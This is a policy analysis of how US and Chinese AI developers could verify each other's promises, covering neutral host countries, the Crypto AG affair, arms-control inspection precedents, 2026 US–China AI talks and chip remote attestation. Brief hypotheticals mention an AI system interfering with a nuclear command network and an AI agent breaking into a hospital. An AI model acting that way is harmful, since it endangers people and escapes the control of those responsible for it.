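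A small technical secretariat could start before any treaty took effect. The organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests began work in March 1997, six months after its treaty opened for signature. The treaty is still not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The organization has nevertheless built some 300 monitoring stations and detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. It sends its data to every member, so a government that distrusts the secretariat can analyze the data itself. But it can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect.

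An AI secretariat would probably face the same limit. It could keep a register of large training runs, agree on common tests for open-weight models, and train a mixed group of inspectors at the facilities of developers that volunteered. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. These steps wouldn't let anyone read Moonshot's training data over the company's objection, but they would allow inspections to start sooner if the United States and China later agreed to them. In the meantime, both governments could see whether the secretariat published results that embarrassed its largest contributors.

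## Neutral countries as hosts for verification

An inspection secretariat needs somewhere to work even before a treaty exists, and a private attestor set up by American and Chinese developers would too. A third country can give either one a legal seat outside the United States and China, courts to hear disputes, visas for experts from each side, and secure premises. It can also promise not to use its own powers against the body it hosts.

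### The promise in a headquarters agreement

A host country usually sets out its commitments to an organization on its territory in a headquarters agreement. These agreements typically bar police from the organization's offices and files, protect staff from having to testify about their work, and require the host to admit the organization's visitors.

A 2007 Swiss law also lets the government grant immunities to some international bodies that were not created by treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, legally a private Swiss association, has had an agreement on immunities with the government since 1993. Gavi, a foundation that buys vaccines for poor countries, got one in 2009, although vaccine manufacturers sit on its board alongside governments. An AI attestor with developers on its board could ask for a similar agreement.

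A host country can obstruct an attestor's work by refusing visas. In 1988 the United States refused to let the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat enter New York to address the United Nations, despite its headquarters agreement with the UN, and the General Assembly moved the debate to Geneva. In 2025 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video instead. An attestor could ask its host to admit anyone on an agreed list of experts, and keep a second office ready in another country.

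A headquarters agreement binds only the host country. An American court can subpoena an American citizen living in Geneva, and China claims similar authority over its own citizens and technology abroad. The AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese export rules.

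### Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates

| | Singapore | Switzerland | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances and intelligence | No alliance treaty with Washington, but American ships and aircraft use its bases | No military alliance; its intelligence service works with American agencies | An American "major defense partner" since 2024; American forces use an air base there |
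| Trade with China | China is its largest partner in goods | Free trade agreement since 2014, but the EU and the United States matter more | China is its largest partner outside oil |
| Compulsion laws | Officials can order people to decrypt data | Intelligence agencies can search cable traffic; parliament is considering wider powers | Few independent checks on the security services |
| Technical staff | A government AI safety institute at a local university | Two leading technical universities; offices of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | A specialist AI university and state-backed model developers |
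| Relevant hosting | A 2025 AI safety conference with American and Chinese researchers | American-Chinese government talks on AI in 2024; a UN dialogue on AI in 2026 | Mediation of Russian-Ukrainian prisoner exchanges |

All three countries depend on American chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have exempted 18 close partners, but none of these three, from limits on buying advanced chips. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May. Their absence from the list of close partners might mildly reassure Beijing, but Washington could still threaten the chip supply of any host that displeased it.

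The Emirates would be the hardest host for a Chinese developer to accept. Abu Dhabi is building a huge data center campus with American approval, and OpenAI plans to use part of it. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. The country is also less physically secure than the other two. Drones struck Amazon data centers there in March 2026, during the war with Iran.

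Singapore has the best record of getting technical people from both sides to meet. Its April 2025 conference brought together researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Tsinghua University, among others, and produced a shared list of research priorities for AI safety. But Singapore also has a financial stake, because GIC, one of its state investment funds, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI might object to that investment as much as Moonshot would.

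Switzerland has the longest experience as a host, but its surveillance law is changing. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat will Gerichtsurteil zur Kabelaufklärung rasch umsetzen* (2025) reports that a federal court found that the intelligence service's radio and cable surveillance violated fundamental rights, and gave the government five years to fix it. *Ständerat sagt «Ja, aber» zu mehr Kompetenzen für Nachrichtendienst* (Diemer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the upper house of parliament followed the lower in backing wider powers for the service in principle. Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email, said in 2025 that it was moving most of its servers abroad because of a separate surveillance proposal.

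The United States can also put pressure on Switzerland through trade. It imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August 2025 and agreed to cut it to 15% that November. Nobody is known to have asked for intelligence favors in return, but a Chinese developer would wonder how long Switzerland would keep a promise under such pressure.

Singapore seems the better place to run tests, and Switzerland the better place to hold records and settle disputes. Luxembourg is also worth considering for records. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonian government data in a Luxembourg data center has protection much like an embassy's. But Luxembourg belongs to NATO, so Chinese developers might want the files encrypted with a key that Luxembourg doesn't hold.

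### The secret owners of Crypto AG

The strongest evidence against trusting an organization because it is based in a neutral country is the case of Crypto AG, a Swiss company near Zug. It sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, which used them to protect diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020, journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of The Washington Post's account, draws on a 96-page CIA history and on recollections that German intelligence officials compiled.

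The relationship had begun in 1951, when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that Washington approved. In 1967 the company launched an electronic model that the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed. Three years later the two intelligence services bought the whole company for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which can be registered without naming the owner. Only one member of the new board knew that the CIA was involved.

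Crypto AG made secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for everyone else. The weakened machines' output looked random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to break it. At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that NSA analysts decoded. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

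### How much the Swiss authorities knew

The Swiss police investigated Crypto AG but failed to find out who owned it. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, recounts how the company's former head of research went to the police in 1977. He told them that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken the cipher machines it exported. Army specialists took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine, and a year later they could neither prove the charge nor rule it out.

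Police investigated Crypto again in 1994, after Iran had jailed one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months. They questioned him and 20 other current and former employees, directors and advisers, but got no further than a Liechtenstein foundation that held West German money.

Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, but told the police it had no sign of this. It wanted to break the weakened machines itself, and later gained reliable access to the technical details with American consent. Only the head of the service and one or two colleagues knew at any time. In 2017 the director of its successor agency refused to accept a written note on the matter, and no defense minister heard of the operation until August 2019.

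GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found the cooperation legal, because Swiss law lets the country's intelligence service join a foreign service in using a Swiss company to gather information about other countries. An attestor in Geneva would therefore have to worry about what its host may lawfully do as well as about foreign spies.

Whether the affair broke the law of neutrality is disputed. Swissinfo quotes the international lawyer Oliver Diggelmann, who calls it a clear violation, and the political scientist Laurent Goetschel, who thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. In its reply to the inquiry, *Fall Crypto AG* (Bundesrat, 2021), the Swiss government denied any breach of the Hague Convention of 1907, which sets out the duties of neutral states. It only partly accepted the committee's proposal that the cabinet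 be told whenever such cooperation involves a Swiss company, and preferred a test based on an operation's political importance.

### What would have exposed the owners

The Crypto AG case shows that an organization based in a neutral country may not have neutral owners. It doesn't show that host countries break headquarters agreements, because Crypto AG was an ordinary company and had no such agreement. Its customers also bought machines whose design they did not control, whereas rival developers could demand to examine an attestor's tools and accounts.

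Checking the ownership papers would help only if the attestor had to name the people behind every owner and donor, and if the rivals treated a missing name as grounds for rejection. In 1994 the Swiss police found that a name was missing but could not act on it. In 2025 the Swiss parliament approved a central register of companies' real owners, but the public can't consult it, so a developer would have to get the names from the attestor.

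Each side should also appoint board members who can read any document and question any employee. At Crypto AG, the CIA and its German partner needed only one informed director to control the company.

Inspecting a product may protect buyers even when they don't know who owns the manufacturer. Crypto AG apparently never sold weakened machines to the Swiss government, whose specialists could test the devices and influence their design. But according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a second Swiss manufacturer, Omnisec, did sell insecure machines to federal agencies. An AI attestor could similarly let engineers from both sides read the source code of its testing software and build the program from that code themselves.

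The host should promise in the headquarters agreement that its intelligence services will neither use the attestor nor help a foreign service to do so. Under the Swiss law that GPDel describes, an agreement without this promise would leave room for another joint operation. The rivals could hardly verify the promise, so the attestor should still keep as little secret material in the host country as it can.

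### Whether a host fears for its reputation

Supporters of neutral hosts can answer that a country whose economy depends partly on hosting would lose a great deal by cheating. The aftermath of the Crypto AG affair weakens this argument. The Swiss Federal Council (Bundesrat) stated that the affair had not damaged Switzerland's credibility and that other countries had barely reacted. The council had an interest in saying so, but there is little sign that international organizations left Geneva over the affair.

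The best-documented diplomatic row was over Switzerland's response to the exposure. Schneier on Security's *Swiss-Swedish Diplomatic Row Over Crypto AG* (2020) recounts that Sweden, which was waiting for equipment, postponed a meeting between the two foreign ministers after Switzerland restricted exports by Crypto AG's successor companies. The exposure also came more than 26 years after Swiss intelligence learned the truth, when most of the officials responsible had little left to lose.

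A host country can lose its reputation for neutrality through its public decisions. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022, Russia said it no longer considered the country neutral and rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukrainian interests in Russia. China might react the same way if Switzerland joined American restrictions on AI.

The Netherlands is a better example of a host that kept its promise. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, Iran and the United States sent thousands of financial claims to a tribunal in The Hague. Each country appoints three of the nine judges, and the other three come from third countries. A subsidiary of the Dutch central bank held the Iranian money used to pay successful American claimants. Although the Netherlands is an American ally, Iran has used the tribunal for more than four decades, and it continued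 to do so after two of the judges it had appointed assaulted a Swedish colleague in 1984.

Iran could accept the Netherlands, a US ally, as host of the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal partly because Iran had its own judges on the tribunal and could read the evidence itself. The Dutch also had little to gain from cheating, since the files mostly concerned contracts and seized property. A host with access to secrets about training a frontier model would be much more tempted to cheat.

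### What can move to the host country

Most of the evidence about whether a developer keeps its promises is in its home country, not in any of these countries. OpenAI and Moonshot keep their records at home, and their staff mostly work there. The United Arab Emirates is a partial exception because OpenAI plans to run models in Abu Dhabi, but that would not help anyone check what the company trains in Texas.

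Open-weight models are easy to test in a neutral country. Engineers from both countries could download Kimi K3.1 Pro in Singapore and run the same tests on the same machines. A closed model is harder to test there, because its developer would have to ship the weights or provide remote access with the safeguards relaxed. Shipping the weights would expose the company's most valuable secret to both the host and the attestor.

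Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider putting a jointly checked data center in a neutral state. They warn that the host could always seize the site by force or, short of that, restrict which people and equipment get in and monitor the signals coming out. They suggest building several centers in different countries, so that no host could win concessions by threatening to close one. American chip licensing might also be an obstacle to Chinese work at these centers.

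Joint research on verification methods would be a less sensitive way to start. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) identify this field as one where rivals may be able to work together, though they caution that a partner could plant a back door in anything the two sides build jointly. A lab in Singapore could develop the tools openly and let each side build its own copy.

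A host country can also keep records that reveal no secrets. Before its next training run, Moonshot could compute a digital fingerprint of its cleaned dataset and deposit it in Geneva. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. If a dispute arose a year later, Moonshot could not substitute a different dataset without being detected. Somebody would still have to check in Beijing that the fingerprinted dataset was free of cyberattack material and was the one Moonshot trained on.

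Dispute meetings are the easiest task to move to a neutral country. A panel in Geneva could decide whether a textbook chapter on memory errors counts as cyberattack material, using examples that both developers supply. An attestor could also interview engineers there, if their governments let them travel. The Information reported in 2025 that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports, so the attestor could not count on witnesses from China being able to attend.

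Inspectors have to be on site to read a developer's full training set, examine an unreleased model on the developer's machines or carry out a surprise inspection. A neutral host country can give them an office, but only the American or Chinese government can let them into the developer's site.

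## Inspection by both sides and the US–China talks

Since the American and Chinese governments would have to approve every visit anyway, they could send their own inspectors instead of using a neutral body. American inspectors would examine Moonshot, Chinese inspectors would examine OpenAI, and each government would trust its own team. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, checked each other's missiles this way for most of the period from 1988 to 2020.

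### How missile inspectors worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 of them by 1991. Each side could make surprise visits to the other's declared sites. The visiting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team of up to ten was coming, but named the site only after the team had landed. The host then had an hour to stop missiles leaving the site and nine hours to get the team there.

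Escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout and could examine their equipment, which the treaty listed. If an inspector wanted a photograph, an escort took it with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each side.

Some Soviet bases that had held the banned SS-20 missile later held the SS-25, which was legal and looked similar inside its canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so American inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister wall. They could tell from the pattern which missile was inside without learning much about how the warheads worked. The two countries had tested the method together beforehand.

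Each side also kept up to 30 people outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Utah plant belonged to a private company, Hercules. The inspectors had no right to move around inside the plants, and mostly checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile.

These inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty had specified, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Inspectors might have missed the missile anyway, because they could visit only declared sites.

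New START, which took effect in 2011, limited long-range nuclear weapons instead of banning them, so inspectors had to count them. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened its nose, keeping the warheads covered so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

| | 1987 missile treaty | New START | Possible AI counterpart |
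|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly quota | 20 surprise visits, later 15 and then 10 | 18 visits | A fixed number of visits to declared data centers |
| Notice before arrival | 16 hours | 32 hours | Similar, with a ban on deleting logs once the team names a site |
| Main question | Are the banned missiles gone? | Are the declared numbers right? | Does the computing at this site match the declaration? |
| Protection for secrets | Escorts, listed equipment | Escorts, covers over warheads | Agreed software that shows inspectors only the answer |
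| End of inspections | May 2001, on schedule | March 2020, because of the pandemic | Either government could probably end them |

Russia refused to restart New START inspections in August 2022, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. In January 2023, American officials reported that they could no longer certify Russia's compliance. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the treaty expired three years later. The two sides carried out 328 inspections under the treaty, all before the pandemic began.

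Neither treaty had a neutral judge. Inspectors recorded what they saw, diplomats from both countries discussed any dispute in a joint commission, and each government drew its own conclusion.

### Three inspections or seven

A disagreement about inspections helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963, according to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

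According to Daley, neither number came from a technical calculation. If seismologists could not explain 50 tremors in a year, and a bomb had caused one of those tremors, three random inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching the right place and seven would have a 14% chance. Inspectors would have chosen sites better than at random, but the choice between three and seven still depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate.

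### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near each country's main nuclear test site. American university scientists had the first one running in Kazakhstan by July, and three stations eventually operated within about 200 kilometers of the Soviet site.

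The Soviet Union had paused its nuclear testing, so at first the stations measured earthquakes and background noise. The ground was quiet and the hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which suggested that nearby stations could detect small explosions. In September 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons, about a thousandth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. But after nuclear testing resumed that year, Soviet officials made the Americans switch the instruments off during tests.

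The Reagan administration disliked the project and at first kept visiting Soviet scientists away from the matching sites in the American West. The stations did not change the administration's position on a test ban, but they showed that a private group could get access, which weakened the argument that Moscow would never allow American instruments on its territory. Supporters of a ban cited the stations in Congress. In August 1986 the House voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but the measure never became law.

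### The Joint Verification Experiment

The US and Soviet governments ran their own experiment in 1988. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had never approved it. American officials suspected that some Soviet tests exceeded the limit and wanted to measure them with a cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast it does so indicates the size of the explosion. Soviet officials preferred seismology, which required less access.

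The two countries tried both methods at each other's test sites. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each country saw how the other's equipment worked and how much it revealed. The Kazakhstan test also gave American seismologists an explosion of known size, which they could use to correct the estimates they made from abroad.

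Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping arms control agreements progress. In June 1990 the two presidents signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which allowed the cable method for larger tests, along with seismic measurements and inspections. Because a cable near a bomb can pick up signals about the bomb's design, the rules also provided for devices to block those signals. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after its signing. The Soviet Union had already held its last nuclear test, so American inspectors never used the cable there under the treaty.

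Another experiment showed how easily a measurement can reveal too much. In July 1989 the Soviet navy let American scientists from the same environmental group point a radiation detector at a nuclear cruise missile on a warship in the Black Sea. The scientists wanted to know whether inspectors could detect a warhead at sea. The readings were enough to tell, but they were also detailed enough for the scientists to work out some of what the warhead contained. An AI inspector who asked for complete training logs to answer one question about a dataset would likewise learn more than the question required.

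### Checks between the United States and China

China has never let another country's inspectors count its nuclear weapons. Sun, of Tsinghua University, writes in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. Still, China and the United States have some experience with more limited checks, in addition to the inspections of audit papers.

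In the 1990s, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The program collapsed the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The accusation was enough to make further cooperation impossible, whether or not the demonstration had leaked anything.

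American officials also visit Chinese companies to check that they use American exports as promised, usually with Chinese officials present. In October 2022 Washington announced that companies whose government blocked these visits could face much tighter export restrictions. China's commerce ministry soon allowed a series of checks, and that December the United States took about 25 Chinese organizations off a list of buyers it had been unable to verify. This bilateral arrangement for inspecting private companies works, but only American officials do the inspecting, and China had strong commercial reasons to accept it.

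On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published a paper by American, Chinese and European scholars on how the United States and China might go further. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) draws on past cooperation to examine what would be possible and how to turn broad goals into checkable claims.

The paper presents oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. The missile inspections are closest to the first, since they relied on people with a right to look. Dong's cryptographic records would fit the second, and checks built into chips or data centers would fit the third. Combining the approaches could reduce what each inspector needs to see, for example by pairing inspectors with dataset fingerprints like the one Moonshot could deposit in Geneva.

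Shih and colleagues leave open who should do the checking. They think that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing, and discussion with public authorities and companies. It is encouraging that Chinese and Western scholars agreed on this much, but their agreement does not bind either government.

### The talks of 2026

Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the two sides negotiated when and where to announce such an agreement, but not whether anyone would adhere to it.

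Trump and Xi revived the subject at their Beijing summit in May 2026. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*, China announced an official AI dialogue as one of the results, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement.

On 20 September, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with an exchange due by November.

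Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Before the talks, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026).

On 11 November the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced the start of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government explained how this would work. Compliance would be very hard to inspect, because an inspector would need to see how each military makes its decisions.

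The incident channel could still be valuable. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. A quick explanation might prevent a war. But the channel carries only what a government chooses to report, so it can't verify compliance. If Beijing said an AI agent had broken into an American hospital by accident, Washington would need the agent's logs to check the claim. A developer that secretly put cyberattack material back into its training data might never cause anything either government would call an incident.

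As far as is publicly known, neither government has named a verifier it would accept or offered to let the other's inspectors into an AI developer. The American position may leave more room for joint inspection than for an international inspectorate. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". An agreement between two governments to send their own inspectors would be easier to defend against that charge.

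In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) favors the more modest course of having the two countries work on safety in parallel, because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Parallel work would produce some of the shared knowledge an inspector needs, but it would not let OpenAI check whether Moonshot had kept a promise.

### What each side would give up

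The main attraction of joint inspection is that nobody has to trust another country's inspectors. Under the two-attestor rule, an American reader needs to trust only the American team, so no neutral country, UN body or accounting firm has to be involved.

In return, each side would have to let the other inspect its developers. Equal access might benefit the Chinese side more, since Moonshot already publishes its weights while OpenAI keeps its best models closed. Daley warns that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring. Agreement is easier when both sides fear a surprise and neither expects to stay ahead.

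What inspectors learn would also stay useful longer in AI than in arms control. A New START inspector who counted ten warheads had not learned how to build a better one, and the count would eventually go out of date. An inspector who read Moonshot's filtering code could take home a method that remained useful after inspections ended. The side that learned more in the first year would then have a reason to look for a pretext to quit.

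Even a narrow check can reveal more than intended. Daley notes that repeated brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst combined them with satellite pictures and hiring records. He calls for "filterability", meaning the inspected side can confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The neutron measurements at Soviet missile bases came close to achieving this for a single question. Nobody has shown that it is possible across a whole system for monitoring AI computing when a state is trying to extract more information.

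Daley thinks the difficulties make one another worse. When a developer worried about spying shows inspectors less, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and politicians who dislike the agreement demand more intrusive visits. Better AI tools for analyzing the evidence help inspectors catch cheats but also make every piece of evidence more revealing.

Either government could also block inspections by delaying visas, disputing a tool or cancelling visits over something unrelated to AI. In 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Developers could reduce the damage by agreeing beforehand that their promises lapse if inspections stop for, say, 60 days, so that neither company stays bound through a long dispute between the governments.

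Each side would also have to decide whom to send. Asia Society finds that in both countries the agencies with expertise in testing AI models are often not the ones with authority. Washington created a dedicated agency to train and supply inspectors before the missile inspections began, but it has no equivalent for AI. OpenAI would also depend on Washington to pass on the findings, as it would with an international inspectorate. Sending OpenAI's own engineers would avoid that dependence but turn the visit into peer review, which even two American companies find hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed this year to stress-test each other's public models.

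These drawbacks are smallest for counting chips, which inspectors could do from outside a declared data center, much as they watched the gates at Votkinsk and Magna. Hidden data centers would be harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders could detect a secret facility with the power of about 10,000 H100 chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would regulate any cluster above 16 H100s, so a secret cluster could be hundreds of times over the limit and still be smaller than the facility in that analysis.

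An AI version of the 1988 experiment would be a better starting point than a promise like Moonshot's about what a company left out of its training. Each country could train a small model for the purpose and plant a breach in some of the records, and the other country's team would try to find the breach with tools both sides had examined. The organizers would then compare what the visiting team detected with what else it had learned. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures, and this experiment would need neither a treaty nor access to a commercial model.

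## Chips and cryptography as attestors

Chips in AI data centers could do some of an inspector's work. They can produce a remote attestation, a cryptographically signed report about their hardware and the software running on it. Moonshot could read such a report about an OpenAI cluster in Texas without sending anyone there or seeing OpenAI's files. But Moonshot would have to trust the people who design, manufacture and program the chips instead of an inspector.

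### How a chip signs a report about itself

Nvidia's data center chips, which most leading American developers use, each contain a private key, a secret number that lets the chip sign messages in a way nobody else can. Nvidia fuses the key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*.

When the chip starts, it runs only firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, that Nvidia has signed (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The chip also computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware, called a measurement.

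To request a report, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, the fingerprints and its security settings, signed with a key derived from the key built into the silicon. An old report would contain a different random number, so the developer can't reuse one from a time when it was complying.

The verifier must then establish that the signature came from a real chip, using a chain of certificates in which the holder of each key vouches for the next. Nvidia (2026) describes the chain for a tray of network switches. It runs from a root key that Nvidia certifies itself, through a key at the company's headquarters and one for each manufacturing facility, to the device. Finally, the verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of approved values. Nvidia supplies that list, a service that does the comparison, and another that shows whether it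 has revoked a certificate.

| Step | Whom the verifier must trust | What that party could do if dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia's engineers | Build in a hidden way to falsify measurements |
| Installing the key | The factory and its staff | Keep a copy of the key |
| Signing the firmware | Whoever controls Nvidia's signing key | Sign firmware that misreports what the chip is running |
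| Certifying the chip | Whoever controls the keys at headquarters and the factories | Certify a program that imitates a chip |
| Comparing the fingerprints | Whoever compiles the approved list | Approve a version with a known flaw |

A state with power over any of these parties could order it to help, since compulsion laws can reach chip vendors as well as evaluators. Someone who controlled Nvidia's root key could also forge reports from any number of chips that don't exist, which could do much wider damage than a corrupt human inspector, who can compromise only the inspections they take part in.

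### What the report leaves out

Nvidia built this system mainly for companies that rent computers from a cloud provider and don't want the provider to read their data. When rival AI developers check each other's compliance, the developer being checked often owns the building and has months alone with the machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" among the threats the system does not cover, and researchers have broken protections of this kind with physical attacks.

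The chip's report covers firmware and settings, and says nothing about whether a training set contains hacking tutorials. To learn which program is running, the verifier also needs a report from the server's main processor, which Intel or AMD makes, so it has to trust a second vendor. Even the extent of the measurements can be unclear to users. In a post on Nvidia's forum, one developer who had worked through the whole procedure still had to ask *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

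Nvidia's protected mode works on groups of up to eight chips, and the check usually happens once, at startup. A verifier would therefore need 12,500 sets of reports for a cluster of 100,000 chips, and would have to repeat them at unpredictable times. The mode reduces output fairly modestly, by between 1% and 7.5% when Nvidia tested it with a large open-weight model.

Outsiders can't fully check the design either. For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), researchers from IBM and Ohio State University read the roughly 4 million register locations that an H100 chip exposes to its host computer. In protected mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. The researchers couldn't tell what most of those 1,042 locations did, because Nvidia doesn't publish the specifications. They also found that Nvidia's patents and one of its presentations are inconsistent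 about which part of the chip produces the attestation report. These findings aren't evidence of a backdoor, but a suspicious rival would want the 1,042 values explained.

### Whether China could trust Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer wrote a few days later that they neither had nor should have kill switches.

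In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democrat in the US House, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to require tracking of chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, covers tracking, and its options include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An industry group that includes Nvidia called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them.

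A location check can use the same kind of key as an attestation. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The check can expose smuggling but can't show what the chip is computing.

The bill would not necessarily require such signals, because the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026) points this out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and adds that a smuggler who knew an inspection date could move chips beforehand. The bill's passage is also uncertain. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it and two related bills. In December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip bills for the annual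 defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Moonshot has reason to be wary of Nvidia even if it doesn't believe the backdoor allegation. If Congress can require Nvidia's chips to report their location, it can later require them to report something else. Washington could impose that change through a firmware update after Moonshot had accepted the chips as attestors.

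Nvidia also has commercial reasons to favor some outcomes. It sells more chips when developers train more models, so it would lose money from a slowdown it helped verify. It has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. These ties would worry a Chinese reader of an Nvidia-signed report about OpenAI more than an American reader of one about Moonshot. Few people expect Nvidia to lie to the US government to protect Moonshot.

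### Huawei's chips

Chinese developers are moving some of their work to Huawei's Ascend chips, partly because Beijing has discouraged them from buying Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference (running a finished model). In January 2026 Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

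American export policy may speed up the move. The defense bill could bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). An attestation system that relied on Nvidia's keys would then cover a shrinking share of Chinese computing.

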